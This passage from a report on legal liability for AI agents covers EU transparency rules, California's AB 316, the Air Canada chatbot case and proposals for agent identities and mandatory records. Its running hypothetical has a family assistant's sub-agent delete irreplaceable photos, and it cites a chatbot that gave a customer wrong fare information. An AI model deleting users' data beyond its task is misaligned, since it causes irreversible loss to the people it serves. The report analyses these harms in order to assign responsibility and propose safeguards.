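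The Commission has also confirmed that the Act covers AI agents, although the Act doesn't define the term (ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026)). Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are interacting with AI. Systems that communicate only with other machines are exempt, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν εκδίδει οδηγίες για τις υποχρεώσεις διαφάνειας της ΤΝ* (2026). The family's assistant therefore has to make clear that it is an AI, but this rule doesn't require it to say that it has created a sub-agent. If the sub-agent wrote to a neighbour to ask for copies of the photos, the provider would have to make sure the neighbour knew the message came from an AI.

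The two EU laws are connected because a court will presume that a product is defective if it can't keep the logs the law requires. The presumption will rarely help rejected job applicants, because their losses are usually financial or involve discrimination, which the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. It should matter more when an AI system in a machine injures someone.

### California's AB 316

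The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

If the family lived in California, neither the assistant's maker nor the model company could defend itself by arguing that the sub-agent had acted on its own. The rule also covers users. If the folder held the only copies of the grandparents' wedding photos and the grandparents sued the family, the family couldn't use that defense either.

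But AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable who wouldn't otherwise be, and it gives the family no new access to the trace. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, or argue that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. An argument that the maker couldn't have foreseen what the sub-agent would do may sound much like the defense the law forbids. Courts will have to distinguish evidence about what the maker could have known from a bare claim that the AI acted by itself.

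The law may not change many outcomes. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had won with the argument the law forbids. The best-known case it cites is Canadian. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for a funeral trip, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02.

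Two industry groups opposed the bill because they feared it would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text addresses most of this concern by expressly allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

### Do sub-agents need identities and mandatory records?

One view is that existing liability law is enough. A company that has to pay when its assistant destroys a family's photos has a reason to prevent that, however many agents the assistant creates. The California Senate Rules Committee similarly expects liability for negligence to encourage companies to invest in safety measures, testing and monitoring. Under this approach, regulators don't have to decide how each product should work. The argument is strongest when one company runs every agent, because the family knows whom to sue, and the company controls the records.

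The opposing view is that agents need identities others can check, and companies should have to keep records of what their agents do. Liability helps only after the harm is done, such as the loss of someone's photos. It doesn't cover many kinds of harm, and small claims may not be worth bringing. A company can also lose or delete the evidence before anyone asks for it.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists standards for agent identity among the areas that still need work. The Australian government commissioned the report, but it makes no policy recommendations. It concentrates on agents from different organisations, which may meet in a shared marketplace or on the open internet. It also describes a simpler case in which one organisation governs every agent and can control the whole system.

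In that simpler case, identifying agents mostly means labelling them reliably in the trace. A legal identity for the sub-agent wouldn't help the family, since the sub-agent has no money and may have existed for only two minutes. Identity matters much more if an unknown company's agent requests access to the folder from the family's assistant.

Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* also cites a model governance framework for agentic AI that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued in 2026. Such a framework doesn't determine who pays the family, but a court could consider it when judging what safety people are entitled to expect.

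The case for mandatory records is stronger than the case for identities, and the records could be limited. For each deletion, payment or message to an outsider, a product could keep the user's request, the sub-agent's exact instructions and any approval. Keeping these for three years would match the time people have to sue under the EU directive. The company would have to protect the private information in the records, and it could encrypt the instructions as long as it could decrypt them for a court.

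The assistant's maker could also have it move deleted files to a recycle bin for 30 days, since records alone wouldn't bring the photos back. If the family noticed the deletion in time, they could restore the folder themselves and would probably have no material loss to sue over.
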